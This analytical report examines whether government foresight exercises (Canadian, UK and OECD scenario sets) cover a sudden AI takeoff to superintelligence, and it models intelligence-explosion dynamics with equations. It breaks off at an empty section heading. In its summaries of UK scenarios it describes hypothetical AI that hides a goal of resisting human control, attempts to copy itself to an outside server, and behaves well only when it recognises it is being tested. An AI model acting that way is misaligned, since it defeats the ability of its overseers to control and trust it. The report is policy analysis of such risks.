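# Sudden takeoff to superintelligence as a scenario missing from foresight reports

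## What a sudden takeoff is and how a foresight exercise works

*Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), a report by the Canadian government's foresight office, Policy Horizons Canada, lists 35 disruptions the country may need to prepare for. The entry on artificial intelligence describes AI use so widespread that society cannot keep up, but does not mention machines more capable than people.

Foresight reports come out of foresight exercises, which are structured studies of several possible futures. Governments and other organisations run them to prepare for more than one outcome. Many of these exercises have left out a sudden takeoff, meaning a rapid move from today's AI to systems far beyond human ability, though several official AI scenario sets from 2026 include one. To judge whether the omission matters, readers need to know what is missing and at which stage of the exercise it was left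 out.

### The scenario

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Definitions vary, mostly over which work counts and how close the match has to be. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the most capable people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, whether it takes an hour or a century.

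The length of a takeoff depends partly on how its start and end are defined. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, start it when AI first comes near human level. They end it either when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas or when AI does almost all economically productive work. Those two endpoints could be years apart, because factories take time to build and laws take time to change, even if AI is already capable enough to do the work. This report uses the first endpoint, which depends only on AI's abilities.

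Arguments about takeoff easily confuse how capable AI becomes, how fast it gets there, and how soon the process begins. If AGI arrives in 2045 and superintelligence follows six months later, the takeoff is very quick even though it is distant. If AGI arrives next year but takes three decades of slow improvement to reach the same level, the takeoff is slow despite its early start. So someone who says that superintelligence is decades away has not said how long it would take to arrive once AGI existed. AI could also stall at about human level, in which case there would be no takeoff, however quickly AGI had come. A quick takeoff doesn't require a jump, since a system that improves steadily every week for a year can go from human level to far beyond it.

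The idea goes back to the first years of computing. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments, includes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good explained how this could happen. A machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

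In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution and perhaps to surprise even the researchers who set it off. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Good's date passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and Vinge's window has about four years left. But a missed date is evidence about when a takeoff starts and has little bearing on how long one would last.

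Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom's slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, the moderate one months or years, and the fast one minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use different ranges, counting anything from days to months as fast and years or decades as slow, so a six-month takeoff is moderate for Bostrom but fast for them.

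A sudden takeoff here means one that lasts from months to about two years. That range is within Bostrom's moderate band, so the scenario doesn't require a machine to transform itself overnight. The upper limit is about two years because most government planning cycles are longer than that. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the same worry about institutions in general, which would have to settle large questions without time for long deliberation or trial and error. If a takeoff lasted only a few months, a government would probably have time to carry out an existing plan but hardly any time to write one.

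### Foresight, forecasting and the futures cone

The UK Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* uses "foresight" to mean the use of specific tools, such as scanning for signs of change or writing scenarios. A typical forecasting model instead projects historical trends forward, perhaps with a high, a medium and a low case. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the same office's manual for policymakers, points out that such a model assumes the whole system will keep working the same way, so it becomes less reliable over the longer term as the world changes. Foresight practitioners start by allowing that the system itself may change.

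Forecasters can also give probabilities to several very different futures, including ones in which trends break, and anyone with a limited budget must eventually decide which futures deserve more of it. Forecasting and foresight therefore differ mostly in the order of the work. People who run a foresight exercise work out what could happen, and what they would do about it, before they ask how likely it is, and sometimes they never ask. In principle, this approach should suit a sudden takeoff well.

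To sort the futures they come up with, practitioners often use a diagram, the futures cone, whose tip is the present and which widens with time. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, traces its main classes to a taxonomy of 1978 and the cone itself to Charles Taylor, who drew a "cone of plausibility" in 1990. The classes run from wide to narrow:

- **Possible** futures might happen, given knowledge that nobody has yet but that somebody might one day gain. Voros's example is warp drive.
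- **Plausible** futures could happen on the current understanding of how the world works.
- **Probable** futures are likely to happen, usually because current trends point that way.

Each class is a subset of the one before it, so everything probable is also plausible, and everything plausible is possible. Preferable futures, the ones people think ought to happen, can fall into any of these classes. Voros added a class of preposterous futures, outside the possible ones, after finding that some people refuse to consider certain ideas about the future.

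Voros treats all these classes as subjective judgements that people make at a particular moment. The 1969 Moon landing went through most of the classes, starting with preposterous, before it happened. A sudden takeoff also has no fixed place in the cone. People who think existing methods could produce one, if companies put enough AI to work on AI research, will call it plausible, while those who think it would take a discovery nobody has made will call it only possible.

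The shape of the cone may also make a sudden takeoff easier to overlook. In a comment on Voros's page, John Verdon objects that the cone implies linear change, when real systems also grow exponentially or shift abruptly from one state to another. The objection seems right, at least for the usual drawing. The cone is narrow near its tip, which suggests that the world two years from now cannot differ much from the world today. A sudden takeoff that began soon would make it very different.

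A disruption is an event or change that breaks with present trends and alters how a society works. Policy Horizons Canada defines it more loosely, as potential events and circumstances that could affect society and the way people live. A wild card is a disruption that people judge improbable but that would have very large effects. Voros notes that any future outside the probable could qualify, so a wild card may be plausible, merely possible, or something nobody has imagined. Calling a sudden takeoff a wild card means that it is unlikely, but leaves open whether it is plausible.

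### From scanning to contingency plan

There is no single right way to run a foresight exercise. The sequence below combines the Government Office for Science's method with the procedure the Cabinet Office uses to compile the UK's risk register, an official list of risks.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Journals, news, interviews, other people's scans | A report on a handful of drivers of change |
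| Choosing uncertainties | A long list of drivers | Critical uncertainties: drivers both important and hard to predict |
| Building scenarios | Two critical uncertainties, as axes | Four written scenarios |
| Scoring or ranking | One worst-case scenario for each risk | Scores for likelihood and impact |
| Risk register | Scored risks | An official list that guides priorities |
| Contingency planning | Scenarios, policy options, register entries | Contingency plans, planning assumptions, signposts |

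Before any of this, the team agrees on a scoping question, which affects what it will notice. In the Government Office for Science's example, a team that studies the future of the car is likely to miss changes that a team studying mobility would catch. Scanners then write short notes, usually a page each, on what is changing, how it bears on the policy area and why it seems important. Ten people writing one note a week produce sixty in six weeks. At a workshop, they place the signs of change on a grid of likelihood against impact and pick perhaps four to eight drivers for the report. The team therefore first judges likelihood well before anyone has written a scenario, although the official advice is to cover improbable drivers too if their impact would be high.

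On the next grid, the team plots drivers by importance and certainty. Important, certain drivers need action now, and the team can monitor or set aside the unimportant ones. The important but uncertain drivers, ideally ten or more, become the critical uncertainties. The team describes each as a line between two opposite outcomes, such as high, steady productivity growth and low, fluctuating growth. It then groups the lines into two independent clusters, which form the axes of a new grid. In a UK project on reaching net zero emissions by 2050, one axis ran from low to high growth and technological progress, and the other from low to high social cohesion and trust in institutions. The four quadrants became imagined societies, including a "Slow Lane Society" and an "Atomised Society". Such scenarios usually look at least 10 to 20 years ahead.

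At this point the team has a set of stories that nobody is obliged to act on. A planning scenario, by contrast, is one that an organisation must test its plans, budgets or powers against. The UK's version is the reasonable worst-case scenario. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), each risk belongs to a department or other government body, and its scenario describes the worst plausible form of that risk, after assessors have set aside highly unlikely variations. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which follows a similar method, makes clear that such a scenario does not predict what is most likely. Assessors then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for its likelihood of occurring within the next five years, and from 1 to 5 for its impact.

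Guidance in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes expert groups, on subjects from cyber security to natural hazards and human behaviour, that are meant to hold the assessments to a consistent standard. Departments receive the spreadsheet in which they enter likelihood and impact only after the worst-case scenario has been agreed. A scenario that looks implausible can therefore be dropped before it is scored.

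Scenarios that are kept go into the classified National Security Risk Assessment, and the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is its public version. The new edition came out on 14 July and added scenarios including cyber-attacks on water infrastructure and police systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. For example, the Cabinet Office's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists a pandemic's impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25%, assuming that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms.

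Contingency plans can come from the scenarios or from the register. The Government Office for Science describes a policy stress test in which small groups each take one scenario as given and judge whether each policy option is robust in it, redundant, or in need of modification. An option that works in some scenarios but fails in others can become a contingency plan, which officials adopt if the world starts to resemble the scenarios where it works. To recognize when that is happening, they need to agree in advance on signposts, which are observable signs that a given scenario is becoming more likely.

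According to a document in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), officials plan from the register by gathering the effects that emergencies have in common, such as mass casualties or disruption to food and water supplies. They use the worst-case scenarios to set how severe, long or widespread each effect could be, and national and local bodies then build their capabilities around these planning assumptions. Plans for common effects also give some protection against risks nobody foresaw. They would help if a sudden takeoff cut off the power or filled the hospitals, but there would be no planning assumption for an effect that none of the assessed risks would cause.

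## What foresight reports say about superintelligence, and what they leave out

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by a small group of forecasters, opens with a well-known version of the complaint that almost nobody plans for superintelligence. The forecasters found it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, and thought society was nowhere near prepared. They wrote that very few people had even tried to set out a plausible path through its development.

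Checking whether foresight reports omit a sudden takeoff to superintelligence requires deciding what counts as including it. One report might describe machines that outdo every expert without indicating whether they took six months or sixty years to get there. Another might warn of AI that improves itself faster and faster, but end its scenario before the AI passes human level. So each report needs separate checks for superintelligence and for a rapid transition.

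A report can leave superintelligence out, mention it (as a wild card, say, or as something people in a scenario fear), make it a variant of another scenario, or give it a full scenario. It can cover superintelligence without using the word. A report counts as describing a rapid transition if AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within about two years, or if the text describes the loop of AI improving AI that could take it there.

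The comparison below covers one general report and five about AI. The general report is Policy Horizons Canada's list of 35 disruptions. In February 2026 the same office published *Foresight on AI*, which has four scenarios. Britain's Government Office for Science has published two reports with similar names. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025, and *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced it in June 2026. At the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) developed four scenarios and eight variants in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has five scenarios that range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

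| Document | Scope | Superintelligence | Rapid transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Horizons Canada, 35 disruptions (2024) | General | Absent | No |
| Government Office for Science, first set (dated January 2024) | AI | Mentioned, as a wild card and as a fear inside one scenario | Yes, in the wild card, without a duration |
| CFG, five scenarios (July 2025) | AI | Full scenario, as an intelligence explosion | Implied by the intelligence explosion |
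| Hobbs and colleagues, OECD (February 2026) | AI | Variant of the fastest scenario | No speed given for the variant |
| Policy Horizons Canada, four AI scenarios (February 2026) | AI | Absent | No |
| Government Office for Science, second set (June 2026) | AI | Full scenario, though not under that name | Yes, with the result in place from 2029 |

The claim that all foresight reports leave out superintelligence is out of date, but the table doesn't show a steady trend towards including it. A government published a set of AI scenarios without superintelligence in the same month that the OECD paper treated it as plausible.

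### Where superintelligence is absent

The AI entry in the 2024 Canadian list, "Artificial intelligence runs wild", describes harms that could all follow from very wide use of AI not much better than the AI of 2024. Companies and countries race each other and cut corners, and regulators fall behind. Biased training data worsens existing inequalities, a flood of AI-made content divides the population, and data centres strain supplies of energy and water. AI also exploits weak points in critical infrastructure. The entry does not describe a loss of control, although its title suggests one.

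The entry says that AI "develops rapidly" but not what it develops into, so only a generous reader might count this as a rapid transition. AI also appears in the top-ranked disruption, in which people can no longer tell what is true, and there too the problem is the volume of content.

The 35 scenarios that Policy Horizons Canada calls plausible include a civil war in the United States, a world war and the spread of cheap homemade bioweapons, so general caution doesn't explain why the list leaves out a sudden takeoff to superintelligence.

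The office also had a procedure that could have caught the missing scenario. It picked out eight "underanticipated" disruptions that it thought deserved more attention than a survey had given them, and explained that people sometimes judge high-impact events improbable because such events are too difficult to imagine or prepare for. That is a fair description of how a sudden takeoff might get lost. The eight are:

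- antibiotics that no longer work
- unmet basic needs
- the sale of people's biological data
- civil war in the United States
- skilled immigrants who choose other countries
- Indigenous government of unceded territory
- uninsurable homes and infrastructure
- world war

All eight were already among the 35. A second look like this can raise the standing of an item that respondents underrated, but it can't add one that was left off the list.

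The office links six of its disruptions, including AI, into a "perfect storm" in which each makes the others more likely and feedback loops speed everything up, but these loops don't include the one behind an intelligence explosion.

The office says that its list of possible disruptions to Canada is not comprehensive, and the list covers many subjects besides AI. Lack of space is a weaker reason for the omission in the 2026 scenarios, which are only about AI. Two of their mock documents are dated 2035, which gives AI five more years to improve than in the main British and OECD scenarios, set in 2030.

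In "AI everywhere all at once", sensors and AI systems monitor people almost everywhere, and a school sends parents a daily report on how much their child fidgeted. In "Wired for connection", AI agents vet their owners' dates, and one becomes the third party in a marriage. In "Algorithms in the shadows", unreliable systems reject tenants for no good reason and give hikers bad advice about bears. In "Automation's ripples and riptides", a company begs the staff it laid off to come back, and an employee elsewhere stays up until midnight correcting an AI system's mistakes by hand.

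These four scenarios would be useful to somebody drafting privacy or tenancy law. They differ in where people use AI and how well it works, but hardly at all in how capable it becomes. In all four, people still install AI, correct it and complain about it. In "Slow Burn", the slowest of the 2026 British scenarios, progress has disappointed, yet by 2030 AI writes nearly all code and many office workers spend the day managing several AI agents at once. The exhausted Canadian seems, if anything, to have worse software in the mid-2030s than these workers have in 2030.

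Policy Horizons Canada invites readers to ask which assumptions about AI's development need challenging, but all four of its scenarios assume that AI will not become much more capable than people. The scenarios condense 20 insights from a companion document, so the office may have considered stronger AI and set it aside. A department that works through all four scenarios will still not come across that possibility.

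The idea has come up in Canadian policy circles. *AI National Security Scenarios* is a workshop report from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Ontario. Its main finding is that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

### From wild card to full scenario

The British documents show how superintelligence went from a marginal topic to a central one in one office's work. The office wrote its first set of scenarios in a hurry for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023. Two of the five scenarios had the top score for capability, and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" came closest to a takeoff.

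In that scenario, shortly before 2030, a large technology company launches a service it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system can work on one task for days or weeks, set its own sub-goals and do almost anything without special training. Productivity rises and some employers shorten the working week. Most people are happy to have the system in their lives.

There is also convincing evidence that the system might be able to improve itself rapidly, though existing safety mechanisms have held this in check so far. Evaluators can't be sure whether it behaves well in tests because it is safe or because it recognises that it is being tested. Some researchers fear that it will get round its guardrails and set off the uncontrolled development of a superintelligence. The scenario ends in 2030 without saying whether this happens.

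Elsewhere, the same document has a three-sentence entry on an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system that can improve itself without human help comes to outperform all humans at all cognitive tasks. The Government Office for Science listed this as a wild card, next to one about people wearing implants to sharpen their minds, and described wild cards as possible but not likely by 2030. It noted that people dispute whether an intelligence explosion could happen at all, but thought policymakers might still want to test their plans against it because the effects could be so large.

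On the futures cone, the office had roughly placed AGI by 2030 among the plausible futures and superintelligence further out. The experts it consulted disagreed even about AGI. Some thought the Knife's Edge outcomes implausible by 2030, while others thought the scenario plausible enough to be worth planning for.

The OECD paper of February 2026 gives superintelligence a little more attention. In "Progress Accelerates", the fastest of its four scenarios, AI matches people at most or all cognitive abilities by 2030. Two variants, labelled speculative, go further. In Variant G, robots also catch up with people, resulting in AGI. In Variant H, AI's cognitive abilities keep growing past the human level, resulting in superintelligence that could exceed the most capable humans at most or all tasks.

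Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways it could do so. AI might do the intellectual work that people already do, only faster, more accurately or on a larger scale, or it might do intellectual work that people cannot do at all. They point out that a machine can have far more computation, data and memory than a brain, though they think superintelligence would probably also need AI that learns much more efficiently.

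The experts consulted for the OECD paper mostly expected the AI of 2030 to fit one of the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues at its present rate. Some found the superintelligence variant plausible by that date, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. The paper concludes that the evidence can't rule out any of the scenarios or variants, and it declines to assign probabilities. This doesn't contradict the British verdict of two years earlier, since a future can be plausible and still unlikely. But the OECD paper says in its main argument that superintelligence can't be ruled out, while the British office had put its version in a box of shocks.

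"Take-Off", the fifth scenario in the new British set, appeared four months later. In it, the leading AI systems outperform expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onwards, because automated AI research set off "rapid recursive improvements", with help from larger models and better algorithms. This is more or less I. J. Good's 1965 argument, and the government's chief scientific adviser recommends the document containing it to every department as a shared baseline. The scenario doesn't use the word "superintelligence", and the glossary defines only AGI, but a system that beats experts at virtually everything is close enough to the usual meaning to count.

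The office names Knife's Edge as the nearest ancestor of Take-Off. Both sets use a scale from 1 to 5, with slightly different labels.

| Factor | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge (first set) | Take-Off (second set) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 5 |
| Access to AI models | 1 | 2 |
| Safety (later "Security") | 4 | 1 |
| Use (later "Adoption") | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | No separate score | 5 |
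| Global cooperation | 2 | 1 |

Capability appears unchanged, but a score of 5, the top of the scale, now means something different. In the first set it meant "Initial AGI", a system that could act without human input and improve itself. In the second set it means AI that outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities. The bottom of the scale also rose, from a system that answers requests under human oversight to one that can automate many digital tasks. The Government Office for Science notes that even this would be substantially more capable than the AI of 2026.

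The most dramatic change is the fall in the safety score. In Knife's Edge, people worry about misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend. In Take-Off, the leading system is already misaligned and its operators don't know. During training, it picked up a goal of resisting human control, which it hides well. It now runs critical systems because the United States and China are in an arms race as tense as the Cold War and officials dismissed the warnings. A leaked memo suggested that the system had tried to copy itself to an outside server. Unemployment is above recession levels, although the economy is booming.

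Part of this change is editorial, because the office merged Knife's Edge with another of its old scenarios, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which already had a 1 for safety. In that scenario, open-source agents do serious damage by accident and in the wrong hands. The tone has also shifted outside the scenario. According to the first set, many experts thought existential risks from AI very unlikely, with few plausible routes to them. A key finding of the second is that AI could do "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments fail to intervene.

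The foreword and introduction justify a new set by citing much stronger AI, much more investment and adoption, and a changed geopolitical landscape. One of the measurements they cite comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The length of software task that the best models could finish unaided about half the time rose from around four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

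The new set also deals with sudden change outside the Take-Off scenario. Each scenario ends with a short outlook to 2040, and two of the calmer ones include a late surprise. In Transformation Economy, AI in 2030 is about as capable as an average person, but the complete automation of AI research could suddenly produce systems that vastly outperform experts. In Slow Burn, slow progress makes it more likely that a later breakthrough catches institutions off guard. These few sentences are the best treatment of a late but quick takeoff in any of the official documents.

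### An endpoint without a path

The official documents now contain a good deal about what superintelligence would be like, but much less about how the world would get there.

This is clearest in the OECD variant, which scores AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 means roughly human level. Superintelligence gets "more than 5" on the seven cognitive abilities. The scale goes no higher, so the same score would apply to a system slightly better than the best human scientists and to one centuries ahead of them. The variant also gives no dates apart from the 2030 horizon.

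That horizon very nearly requires a sudden takeoff in this variant, although readers have to infer this themselves. If AI reached human level in 2028 and superintelligence by 2030, the takeoff would have lasted two years at most. The historical analogy for the parent scenario, the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing, if anything suggests a slower takeoff, because that fall took two decades. The parent scenario is based on a trend that does accelerate, but the authors use the trend to estimate what AI could do in mid-2030, not how long any advance beyond human level would take.

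The OECD paper also leaves out consequences. It is about capabilities, so Variant H doesn't describe job losses, an arms race or the decisions a government would face. That is a sensible limit for a technical baseline, but someone else has to turn the variant into a scenario before officials can use it.

Take-Off describes many consequences of superintelligence and dates its arrival, but it does not say when AI reached human level. Elsewhere, the office advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI, partly because nobody agrees on a definition. That advice is reasonable, but without a date for human-level AI, nobody can time the takeoff. By the office's account, the AI of mid-2026 surpassed experts only in certain domains. If that falls short of human level overall, AI went from human level to superintelligence within about three years, and the natural reading is a takeoff of two years or less,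 though this is still an inference.

The bigger gap is that the scenario mostly describes the world in 2030. It includes a few events, such as the sudden shifts in the workforce from 2029, but no sequence that a planner could work through. It leaves out what officials in London would know three months in, and when they would last be able to restrict the system's access to power grids or payment systems. A snapshot is enough for most risks, because the situation changes slowly enough to work out a response later, but in a sudden takeoff the order and timing of events are most of what a government needs to think about.

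In Take-Off, the US government keeps the newest systems to itself. Several months later it gives limited access to the other members of Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and Canada, and the public waits several months more. This delay would be a nuisance in a ten-year takeoff, but in a one-year takeoff British officials would spend much of the year assessing systems that their American counterparts had already replaced. The office mentions the delay under market structure but does not draw this conclusion.

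The AI in Take-Off may also be less extreme than its capability score suggests. Companies still pay people to record themselves doing tasks the AI finds hard, clinical trials still hold up new drugs, and growth has only returned to the high rate of the post-war boom. The scenario describes a world at the threshold of superintelligence. Only the outlook covers what might come afterwards, when growth could become unprecedented and a misaligned system could "pose an existential threat". One argument for this restraint is that a tax official can use a scenario that still has wages and protest marches, but might not use one without them.

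The office deliberately leaves new UK policy out of its scenarios so that departments can try their own policies in each one without a built-in answer. That is good practice for a testing tool, but it also means that Take-Off does not show any British minister making a decision or explain which powers a minister would have. The office provides instructions for exercises that could fill this gap and leaves departments to run them.

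At least one department, the Department of Health and Social Care, has started using these scenarios. It took Augmented Growth (the scenario with an economic boom and mostly secure AI), Transformation Economy and Take-Off, moved each further into the future, and tested them with clinicians, regulators and people from the AI industry. It treated highly capable AI as a baseline rather than as one possibility among several. This is modest evidence that including a scenario matters, since officials are far more likely to work with one that is already included. But the department chose to do this, and other departments don't have to, because Take-Off is not a planning scenario.

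A further weakness is that the main British and OECD scenarios describe the world of 2030, so a takeoff that began in 2035 would fall outside them. Only the outlook paragraphs in the second British set come near it. The scenarios are also slow to reach readers. The first British set was published about 15 months after the date it carries, and a takeoff at the quicker end of the range could begin and end in that time.

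So the complaint in *AI 2027* still holds in a narrower form. The AI Futures Project wrote of a path through superintelligence, and an arrival date and a capability score only begin to describe one.

### Is it now only general reports that leave it out?

The comparison can't show that the specialists have caught up but the generalists haven't, because it includes only one general report, from 2024. It leaves out the best-known general series: the US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends*, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*, the EU's *Strategic Foresight Report* and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends*. Testing that conclusion would require checking the latest edition of each against the same two questions.

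The pattern has other possible explanations. Both documents that omit superintelligence come from Policy Horizons Canada, so the omission may be particular to that office and not typical of general reports. The documents' age may also matter. When the Canadian list came out in 2024, the British office still listed superintelligence as a wild card. A general report written in late 2026 might cover it quite differently.

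The reports that include the scenario aren't independent of one another either. The British office thanks Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, among the outside experts who helped with its 2026 set. The UK's AI Security Institute also worked on that set, and a member of the institute's staff was one of the nine experts interviewed for the OECD paper. This overlap makes the two documents weaker evidence of a general change of mind than two independent ones would be, though shared advisers are normal in a small field and may all be right. All the governments involved are also Western or belong to a mostly Western group, and the sample contains nothing from China, which produces much of the best AI.

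A handful of documents can refute sweeping claims. Official foresight sometimes covers superintelligence, since the British set of 2026 has a scenario built around it. Foresight focused on AI can also leave it out, as the Canadian scenarios of the same year do.

A full check might show that general reports do worse than reports on AI alone. In a list of 35 disruptions, AI gets an entry or two, which have to cover deepfakes, bias, energy use and everything else. A team that works only on AI scenarios is more likely to treat capability as uncertain, as the British and OECD teams did, and then it has to decide how capable AI becomes in the highest case. The Canadian AI scenarios fit this explanation, because none of the four depends on how capable AI becomes. But treating capability as uncertain doesn't guarantee that a report will cover superintelligence. The British team did so in its first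 set of scenarios, but put the top of the scale at AGI.

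## How a sudden takeoff could happen, and the evidence on its speed

A scenario team that extends its capability scale beyond AGI also has to decide how quickly AI could move up it. The main argument for a takeoff of two years or less is still I. J. Good's, in which AI itself does the research that leads from AGI to superintelligence, although people could in principle do all of it. Economists and AI researchers have since put the argument into equations, and in 2026 they added some measurements.

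### The feedback loop

AI companies now employ people who use AI to improve AI. Suppose AI could do all of that work. The loop would run like this:

1. AI researchers find a better algorithm. The company can use it to run the same AI on less computing power ("compute" for short), or to train a more capable AI with the compute it already has.
2. The company puts the gain into research, by running more AI researchers or better ones.
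3. The larger or better workforce finds the next improvement sooner, provided that the next improvement isn't too much harder to find.

A company can't do the second step with people, who take more than twenty years to raise and educate. In 2025 Forethought estimated that the amount of AI work a given stock of compute could do was growing about tenfold a year, and the compute available for running AI about 2.5-fold. Together, those trends would make the AI workforce grow 25-fold a year, while total human research effort grows by less than 5%.

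This loop needs no new chips or factories, so people often call it a software intelligence explosion. It is the usual candidate for a sudden takeoff because a chip factory takes years to build, while a company can load a better algorithm onto every machine in a data centre within days.

The third step is the doubtful one, because researchers in any field tend to make the easy discoveries first, and a workforce that doubles every few months will use them up quickly. The loop will speed up if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of new discoveries, and otherwise it will fizzle out.

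### When progress accelerates

Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe this contest with an equation that economists use for innovation in general. In slightly different notation, it is:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−b) · R^a

Here A is the level of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. R is research effort. The exponent a is the return to effort. If a is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. If a is lower, it brings less than twice, because some of the extra researchers get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software gets better. The constant c sets the starting pace.

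Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c · R^a / A^b, which rises with research effort and falls as progress accumulates. With human researchers, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. With fully automated research, R grows in step with A, and the growth rate becomes c · A^(a−b). Progress then accelerates only if a exceeds b. If b is larger, each doubling of A takes longer than the one before, even though AI does all the research.

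In this example, b is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 6 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the previous one.

| Return to effort (a) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 21 months | 121 months |

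Ten doublings make A about a thousand times larger. A company with a = 1.2 reaches that level in just under three years, while one with a = 0.8 takes ten years, although nobody could tell the two apart six months in.

In the top row, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, so even infinitely many doublings would take only about 46 months in total. On paper, A becomes infinite in the fourth year. This is physically impossible, so at some point the exponents would have to change or the company would run out of something the equation doesn't include. For simplicity, Chan and colleagues leave out limits on compute and data.

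Acceleration alone doesn't make a takeoff sudden, either. Even in the top row, only the first five of ten doublings fit within two years, taking about 23 months. The length of the first doubling matters just as much. Chan and colleagues set it at about 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the compute needed to train an AI of given ability. With that starting value, ten doublings take 26 months if a is 1.2 and 91 months if a is 0.8. Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence.

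The effect of better software also depends on whether it makes AI more efficient to run or to train, and Chan and colleagues treat these cases separately. In the first case, every improvement lets the company run more copies of the same researcher, while in the second, every improvement gives it a more capable researcher from the same compute. A thousand times as many human-level researchers would be an enormous workforce, but none of them would be a superintelligence, so the first case leads to a takeoff only if they then work out how to build something smarter than themselves.

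### How a smooth trend can hide a discontinuity

An official scenario contains a similar runaway series. Hobbs and colleagues start from the length of software task that AI can finish unaided, which had been doubling every seven months. In their accelerating scenario, each doubling is 10% faster than the last.

That sounds like a modest adjustment. But if each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, the doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.7, and so on, and the whole endless series adds up to 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months. The first 16 doublings take 57 months. The next 16 take less than 11. (If "10% faster" instead means dividing by 1.1 each time, the series lasts 77 months, which changes little.)

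The scenario uses the curve's value in 2030. If the series began in October 2025, the cut-off for the evidence in the OECD paper, month 57 would fall in July 2030 and month 70 in August 2031. A reader who sees only the mid-2030 value sees a large but ordinary number and cannot tell that the curve goes vertical thirteen months later. The starting rate may also be out of date. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier measurements. With that starting rate, the same 10% rule makes the curve go vertical after 40 months.

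An AI could have an infinite task length without being a superintelligence, though. A competent but unremarkable worker who never lost track of the task could finish one of any length, given enough time. The arithmetic does show that a team can adopt an accelerating trend, read a sensible value off it and miss that it has assumed a discontinuity just past its forecast horizon. To notice, the team would have to check what the curve does in the following year.

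### Estimates of the returns

The loop accelerates only if a exceeds b, so researchers often ask whether the ratio a/b is above 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues as the most detailed attempt to measure this ratio. The study's estimates for different kinds of software fall on both sides of 1. Google DeepMind concluded that the returns might be high enough for runaway growth and that companies should prepare for the possibility, though the evidence wasn't conclusive.

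The ratio is hard to estimate, partly because good data on research effort at the leading companies is scarce. Historical estimates may also be a poor guide, because they come from human researchers who had more compute every year. And a = 1.2 for a few thousand people may not hold for ten million copies of one AI, which might all make the same mistake at once.

Eth and Davidson (2025) read the evidence more favourably in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, arguing that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. A follow-up, Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, estimates a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These years of progress are measured at recent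 rates, which reflect gains from both compute and software, and the explosion would have to match them with software alone.

Three years of AI progress is a lot. In early 2023 the best models did little better than guesswork on difficult science questions, and by early 2025, as Forethought noted at the time, they outscored people with doctorates. The follow-up includes an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, in the extreme case, a million-fold software improvement might take a company from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. Forethought calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the specific numbers. That seems about right, since the probabilities are informed guesses, though by people who have thought about the question for longer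 than almost anyone else.

### What could slow the loop down

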